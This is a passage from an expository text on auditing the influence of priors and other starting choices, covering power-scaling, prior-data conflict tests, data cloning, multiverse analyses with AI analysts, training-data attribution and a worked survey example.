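Changing the prior adds 0.10 in both columns, and changing the data adds 0.20 in both rows. The prior therefore accounts for one third of the 0.30 difference between the top left and bottom right cells. The contributions add up because the estimate is κm/(κ+n) plus s/(κ+n). With κ and n fixed, the first term depends only on the prior mean, m, and the second only on the number of responders, s.

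Now suppose the second trial is larger instead of more successful, with 110 responders among 200 patients:

| Prior mean | 11 of 20 respond | 110 of 200 respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.543 |
| 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.557 |

The total difference is now 0.057. Changing the prior first adds 0.100, and then changing the data subtracts 0.043. In the other order, the data add 0.043 and the prior adds only 0.014. Statisticians call this an interaction. It arises because the extra patients pull both estimates towards 0.55, which raises the estimate under the original prior and lowers the one under the new prior.

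Averaging over the possible orders is one way to get a single answer. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. The Shapley value of the prior is (0.100 + 0.014)/2, or 0.057, and that of the data is (−0.043 + 0.043)/2, or 0. The two values always sum to the total difference. The data's value is 0 here even though the larger trial cut the gap between the analysts from 0.100 to 0.014. When an interaction is this large, the four estimates are more informative than any split of the total difference.

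Shapley values also take a lot of computation when there are many choices. An auditor could change ten choices with two settings each in 3.6 million orders, but needs only the 1,024 combinations of settings to calculate the averages.

### Power-scaling

An analyst who has fitted one model often has no rival prior to compare it with. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, make small changes to the existing one instead. They raise the prior to a power α near 1:

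$$\text{posterior}_\alpha\;\propto\;p(\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(y\mid\theta)$$

Raising the prior to a power α above 1 strengthens it, and a power below 1 weakens it. Raising the likelihood to a power instead is like having more or fewer observations. For a normal prior, the power multiplies κ. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the data are one measurement of 5 with a standard error of 1. The estimate is 4.31. It falls to 3.79 if α is 2 and rises to 4.63 if α is 0.5.

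Refitting a large model for every α would be slow, so Kallioinen and colleagues' R package, priorsense, reuses the draws from the original posterior and weights each one by p(θ)^(α−1). With α = 1.1, a draw with twice the prior density of another gets 7 per cent more weight. The package measures how far the reweighted posterior is from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports the rate of change per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

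The two sensitivities together suggest a diagnosis:

| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are weak relative to the prior |

In one example, Kallioinen and colleagues predict people's body fat from thirteen measurements and give every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only the coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to the prior, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so a one-centimetre difference in wrist size goes with a larger difference in body fat. The prior therefore pulled that coefficient too strongly towards zero. With priors adjusted to each measurement's spread, the coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the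 sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

Their banknote example shows the other pattern. Six measurements perfectly separate 100 genuine Swiss notes from 100 counterfeits, so the likelihood sets no upper limit on the size of the coefficients. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and most were barely sensitive to the likelihood. No choice of prior would remove this sensitivity, so the analyst has to justify the prior on other grounds.

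Power-scaling does not measure the persistence share. If w is the persistence share for a normal mean, then doubling α moves the estimate at an initial rate of

$$\ln 2\;\,w(1-w)\,(\mu_0-\bar y)$$

where μ₀ is the prior mean and ȳ is the average of the data. A prior with half the weight that happens to be centred on ȳ would not move the estimate at all, although moving its centre by 1 would move the estimate by 0.5.

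The method also misses some serious errors. The drug analyst's prior, spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, would pass, because raising it to a power leaves it flat within that range and zero outside it. The table above would suggest that the data dominate, even though the prior keeps the estimate below 0.5. In a model of ear infections in children, Kallioinen and colleagues tried an unreasonable prior for how much the children differed. Power-scaling flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, which the same prior had also changed.

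Priorsense can also raise false alarms. Its worked example fits a mean and a standard deviation to 100 data points and diagnoses a conflict for both, although only the prior for the mean matches the data poorly. The program scales both priors together, so a bad prior for one parameter can probably trigger a warning about another.

Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior just to make the warnings stop. They changed the body-fat prior because its strength was unintended. If it had been based on real knowledge about wrists, the conflict might have been a reason to re-examine the data. They also checked accuracy separately in a model of crime rates in 47 US states, using two priors with the same mean, 0.3, for the share of variation that the model explains. The stronger prior (κ = 10) gave a posterior median of 0.42, while the weaker one (κ = 1.5) gave 0.72 and predicted left-out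 states better.

### Testing for a conflict between prior and data

A simpler method is the prior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and checks whether the data are plausible. The Mplus default prior that Smid and Winter discuss would fail, because it would produce classes with average mathematics marks in the tens of thousands.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, turn this into a formal test. They calculate the probability, under the prior, of a result no more probable than the one observed. For a success rate, the probability of t successes in n trials is an average over all the rates that the prior allows:

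$$m(t)=\int_0^1\binom{n}{t}\theta^{t}(1-\theta)^{n-t}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Their example is a beta prior with mean 0.2 and κ = 25, followed by ten trials. Nine successes give a P-value of 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the prior and the data conflict, and one success gives 0.74. For the drug trial, the same calculation gives 0.43 for the first analyst and 0.30 for the second, so the data conflict with neither prior, although the priors lead to different estimates.

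Evans and Moshonov insist on checking the model before testing the prior. If the responses came in long runs that no fixed response rate would produce, testing the prior would make no sense. They therefore test the prior using only the part of the data that carries information about the parameter, which here is the total number of successes.

A uniform prior cannot fail this test for a fixed number of trials, because it makes every total equally probable. Passing also doesn't mean that the prior has little influence. In *bayprior*'s example clinical trial, 18 of 40 patients had responded at the interim analysis, and the P-value was 0.50. This P-value shows that the result was unsurprising under the prior, but it doesn't measure how far a different prior would move the estimate.

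Nor does a failure always matter. As *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out, there may be enough data to swamp the prior. Evans and Moshonov compare the most probable rate under the chosen prior with the most probable rate under a uniform one. The difference is never more than

$$\frac{\kappa-2}{\kappa-2+n}$$

With κ = 25, an analyst who can tolerate a difference of 0.05 needs at most 437 observations, whatever their outcomes. After nine successes in ten trials, the actual difference is 0.51.

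Another approach is to measure how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) uses this distance to test whether the prior conflicts with the data. *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (Mikhaeil and Green, 2025) uses such a distance to measure how much a field has learned from a study. For normal distributions, it is the square root of the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation. In one example, an experiment estimated that lawn signs raise a candidate's vote share by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the distance is 4.0.

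This distance is a flawed measure of the data's contribution because it depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 50 instead of 5, the posterior mean would rise only from 2.2 to 2.5, but the distance would be 48, twelve times as large. A designer could therefore make a study look far more informative just by claiming to have known less beforehand. Mikhaeil and Green themselves warn that priors with similar posteriors can imply very different amounts of learning.

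### Data cloning

Data cloning tests whether more data would remove the prior's influence, which neither a conflict test nor a small change in α shows. Subhash Lele, Brian Dennis and Frithjof Lutscher introduced the method in 2007. It fits the model to K copies of the same data. If the data can determine a parameter, its posterior variance falls towards zero as K grows, ideally in proportion to 1/K. Otherwise the variance levels off above zero, because part of the prior remains (Peacock, Krkošek and colleagues, 2016, *Study design and parameter estimability for spatial and temporal ecological models*).

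The parcel on the faulty scale shows both patterns. The weight and the scale's error each have a prior standard deviation of 1 kg, and suppose the average reading has a standard error of 1 kg. The posterior variances are:

| Copies of the data | Variance of the parcel's weight | Variance of weight plus error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

With one copy, the two variances are equal. The clones reveal that the readings determine the sum but not the parcel's weight.

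Peacock and colleagues used up to 25 clones (copies of the dataset) to plan a survey that would estimate how many of the parasites on young salmon came from a fish farm and how many from wild fish. When the sixteen sampling sites were too close together along the migration route, the researchers could not separate the two sources, however many fish they examined at each site. An auditor can run this check on simulated data before anyone pays for a real survey.

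Cloned data contain no new information, so the narrow posterior they produce is only a diagnostic. *Assessing Ecosystem State Space Models* (2021) notes that cloning can show whether a parameter is estimable but doesn't guarantee that the program has converged on its true value. According to *Practical Consequences of the Bias in the Laplace Approximation to Marginal Likelihood*, the diagnostic also works only if the parameter values that fit equally well form one connected set. Cloning examines the effect of one prior, as *PrioriTree* points out, so comparing priors requires a separate analysis.

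### Global sensitivity analysis

Changing one setting at a time misses interactions. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together and divides the variance of the results among them. The share that belongs to setting X on its own is

$$S_X=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{result}\mid X]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{result})}$$

In the example with 20 and 200 patients, the prior's share is 0.64, the data's share is 0, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining 0.36. The Shapley values did not show this interaction separately.

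*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) applies this approach to the decisions in a data analysis to find which ones matter most. The ranking depends on the ranges the auditor tries. In Davidson's forecasts of AGI, the first-trial probability seemed very important partly because it ranged from 1/10,000 to 1/2. An auditor who varied it only between 1/300 and 1/200 would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

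### The form of the model

All these methods can leave the form of the model unexamined. If the model is a straight line, power-scaling makes the likelihood stronger or weaker but still fits a straight line, and cloning the data concentrates the posterior around the best straight line. A global analysis can include other model forms, but only if the auditor thinks of them.

One remedy is to give the same data and question to several independent analysts. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The conclusions were more consistent, with 74 per cent of reanalyses reaching the same one as the original study, 24 per cent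 finding no clear effect and 2 per cent finding the opposite effect.

Studies with large samples fared no better than those with small ones. We would expect this if the differences come from choices that more data do not correct, such as how to define a variable. Conclusions from experiments were more robust than those from observational data. Analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference. Aczel and colleagues caution that most studies had only five reanalyses, and that the analysts had seen the original study. Seeing it may have anchored some of them, while others may have wanted to reach a different result.

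The other remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which one team lists the defensible options for each decision and runs every combination. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) ran 3,072 versions of one published study. Only six matched the original on all four of its outcomes.

Both methods used to take an enormous amount of work. One finance study needed 343 researchers and about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), which repeated the study's design with 150 AI agents for $1,558. The agents disagreed too, often because of a single choice. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but the span was at most 0.25 points among agents that all measured volume in dollars or all measured it in shares.

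Showing the agents the five top-rated reports removed most of their disagreement, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among analysts who have read the same report is therefore weak evidence that their conclusion is robust.

For their main study, Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices in a published paper and a second rejects invalid options before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In one paper, every valid version of the analysis gave the same direction, but only 30 per cent were significant. Five papers contained explicit claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

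An auditor who uses AI analysts also becomes a designer, because the prompt is another starting point. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others that it was plausible, and they encouraged still others to look for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones. The difference persisted among analyses that passed an AI auditor's check. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect by comparison, so most of the difference came from telling agents to look for support.

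The options in a multiverse need as much justification as the original choice. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites Auspurg's criticism that one large multiverse overstated the uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports an argument by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most multiverses include options without any explanation of why they are reasonable alternatives. The share of versions that support a conclusion is not a probability. If 5 of 10 versions support it, adding ten minor variants of those five raises the share to 75 per cent without adding any evidence.

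### Swapping the parts of a trained system

Nobody can write down a trained network's prior and raise it to a power, so the closest equivalent of the first table in this section comes from training each of two base models on each of two datasets. Comparing models trained on the same data shows how much of the base models' original difference remains. Christian and colleagues found the inherited preference for "freedom" or "love" this way. The effect of the data shows up in the difference between models that started from the same base but were trained on different datasets. Each combination needs several random seeds, because a difference between base models means little if two runs of the same combination differ as much.

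Separating the effects of a base model's architecture, size and pretraining text requires pretraining models that differ in only one of them.

Varying the amount of data shows whether more would help. If the gap between two systems shrinks as a prior's influence does, from g₀ at the start to g after n examples, then

$$\frac1g=\frac1{g_0}\left(1+\frac n\kappa\right)$$

so a plot of 1/g against n is a straight line. Gaps of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.14 after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples fit such a line with a κ of about 6,700, which suggests that the gap would fall to 0.06 after 100,000. Gaps of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.30 do not fit one, and suggest that this kind of data will leave a lasting difference.

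Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, takes less compute because it needs only one run. It can show when a trait appeared and whether it has stopped changing. But developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of a run, so a trait may level off because the updates are small, even if more data could still change it. Separate runs with different amounts of data avoid this problem.

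### Tracing outputs to training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples responsible for a particular output. The basic tool is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how a quantity f, such as the probability of an answer, would change if training had given one example z slightly more weight:

$$\text{influence of }z\approx-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

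Here L(z) is the model's loss on the example, and H is a matrix describing how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights.

In the drug trial, the first analyst's estimate is 15/30. Giving one responder slightly more weight raises it at a rate of 1/60 per unit of weight, so removing that patient should lower it by 0.0167. The actual fall, to 14/29, is 0.0172. If we add up the influences of all ten imaginary patients, removing the prior should raise the estimate by 0.033, but it rises by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.55. The approximation is less accurate for large groups than for one example, and a designer's choice usually affects the whole dataset.

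For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) are meant to make attribution practical for language models, but accuracy remains a problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated several attribution methods, but it used small GPT-2 models, a sample of the training data and one random seed, even though influence estimates are known to vary with the randomness of training. It is safer to treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by retraining the model with changed data, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does for the internal parts of a model.

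*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain what a model learned, since the examples that influenced it most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. When an audit traces an answer to a document, the developers are also a source of that answer, because they chose which documents to include and how often to repeat them.

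The main obstacle for outsiders is that they cannot rerun pretraining. A leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars to train, and its developer rarely publishes the data, the checkpoints or even the base model. A university group can fine-tune small open models in every combination or study projects such as OLMo and Pythia, which publish their data and checkpoints. With a closed model, outsiders can vary the prompt and measure the answers, but only the developer can find out which stage of training produced them.

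### Randomised openings and question formats

Markets and surveys are easier to audit because an operator can assign starting values at random, as Rasooly and Rozzi did with price shocks. A site might open a random half of its new markets at 0.40 and the rest at 0.60. The persistence share is the difference between the two groups' average prices a month later, divided by the initial gap of 0.20.

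The number of markets this takes depends on how much prices vary for other reasons. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

$$N\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the later prices. If σ is 0.30, detecting a persistence share of 0.5, or a difference of 0.10, takes 144 markets per group. Detecting a share of 0.1 takes 3,600.

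Most of that variation comes from the questions, since some events are much more likely than others. An operator could remove it by opening two markets on the same question at different prices. If the prices in such pairs typically differ by 0.05 for other reasons, about 50 pairs would be enough to detect a share of 0.1. This works only if traders can't see both markets. Otherwise they will trade the difference away and make the opening price look less persistent than it is.

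A survey designer can randomise each feature of a question separately. Four versions of the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction question, showing each scale with and without examples, would separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples. If people's answers typically differ by a factor of 100 (σ = 2 in powers of ten), 128 people per version would be enough to detect a threefold effect of either feature. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take four times as many people. A change of format has no starting value to divide by, so the designer should report the difference instead of a persistence share.

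### A procedure and an example

The same steps work for a statistical model, a trained system, a market or a survey:

1. List the choices that someone made before the data came in, including defaults, the form of the model and the rules for leaving data out.
2. For each choice, write down a range that a critic would accept as reasonable, before seeing any results.
3. Hold the data fixed and vary each choice over its range. Then run the combinations, or a random sample if there are too many.
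4. Report the persistence share for each numerical starting value and the change in the result for every other choice. Say whether any combination changes the decision.
5. Publish the settings, the code and the full set of results, so that someone with a different range can repeat the audit.

These steps measure persistence. To find out whether a setting makes the answers more accurate, the auditor must also score the answers against outcomes the system has not seen, as Ergun and colleagues did in their replay.

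Suppose a town asks 60 households whether they would use a food-waste collection. Thirty say yes, 20 say no and 10 do not reply. The town will start the service if it estimates that more than half would use it. Its analyst leaves out the households that did not reply and uses a beta prior with a mean of 0.5 and a κ of 10. The resulting estimate is 35/60, or 0.583. Take-up in similar towns has ranged from 40 to 60 per cent. A critic suggests that people who ignore a survey would ignore the collection too.

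| Choice | Analyst's setting | Alternatives | Estimates under the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.567 and 0.600 |
| κ | 10 | 5 and 20 | 0.591 and 0.571 |
| Households that did not reply | Leave out | Count as no | 0.500 |

The persistence share of the prior mean is 0.033/0.20, or one sixth. Combining the alternatives for the prior mean and κ with both rules for the missing households gives eight estimates, from 0.475 to 0.600. The rule for missing households accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in these estimates. If the analyst leaves those households out, every estimate is above 0.54 and the prior cannot change the decision. If the analyst counts them as "no", the estimate is below 0.5 with a prior mean of 0.4 and above 0.5 with a prior mean of 0.6.

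The town would therefore learn more by phoning the ten households than by debating the prior. If six of them said yes, the estimate would be at least 0.55 under every prior in the audit.
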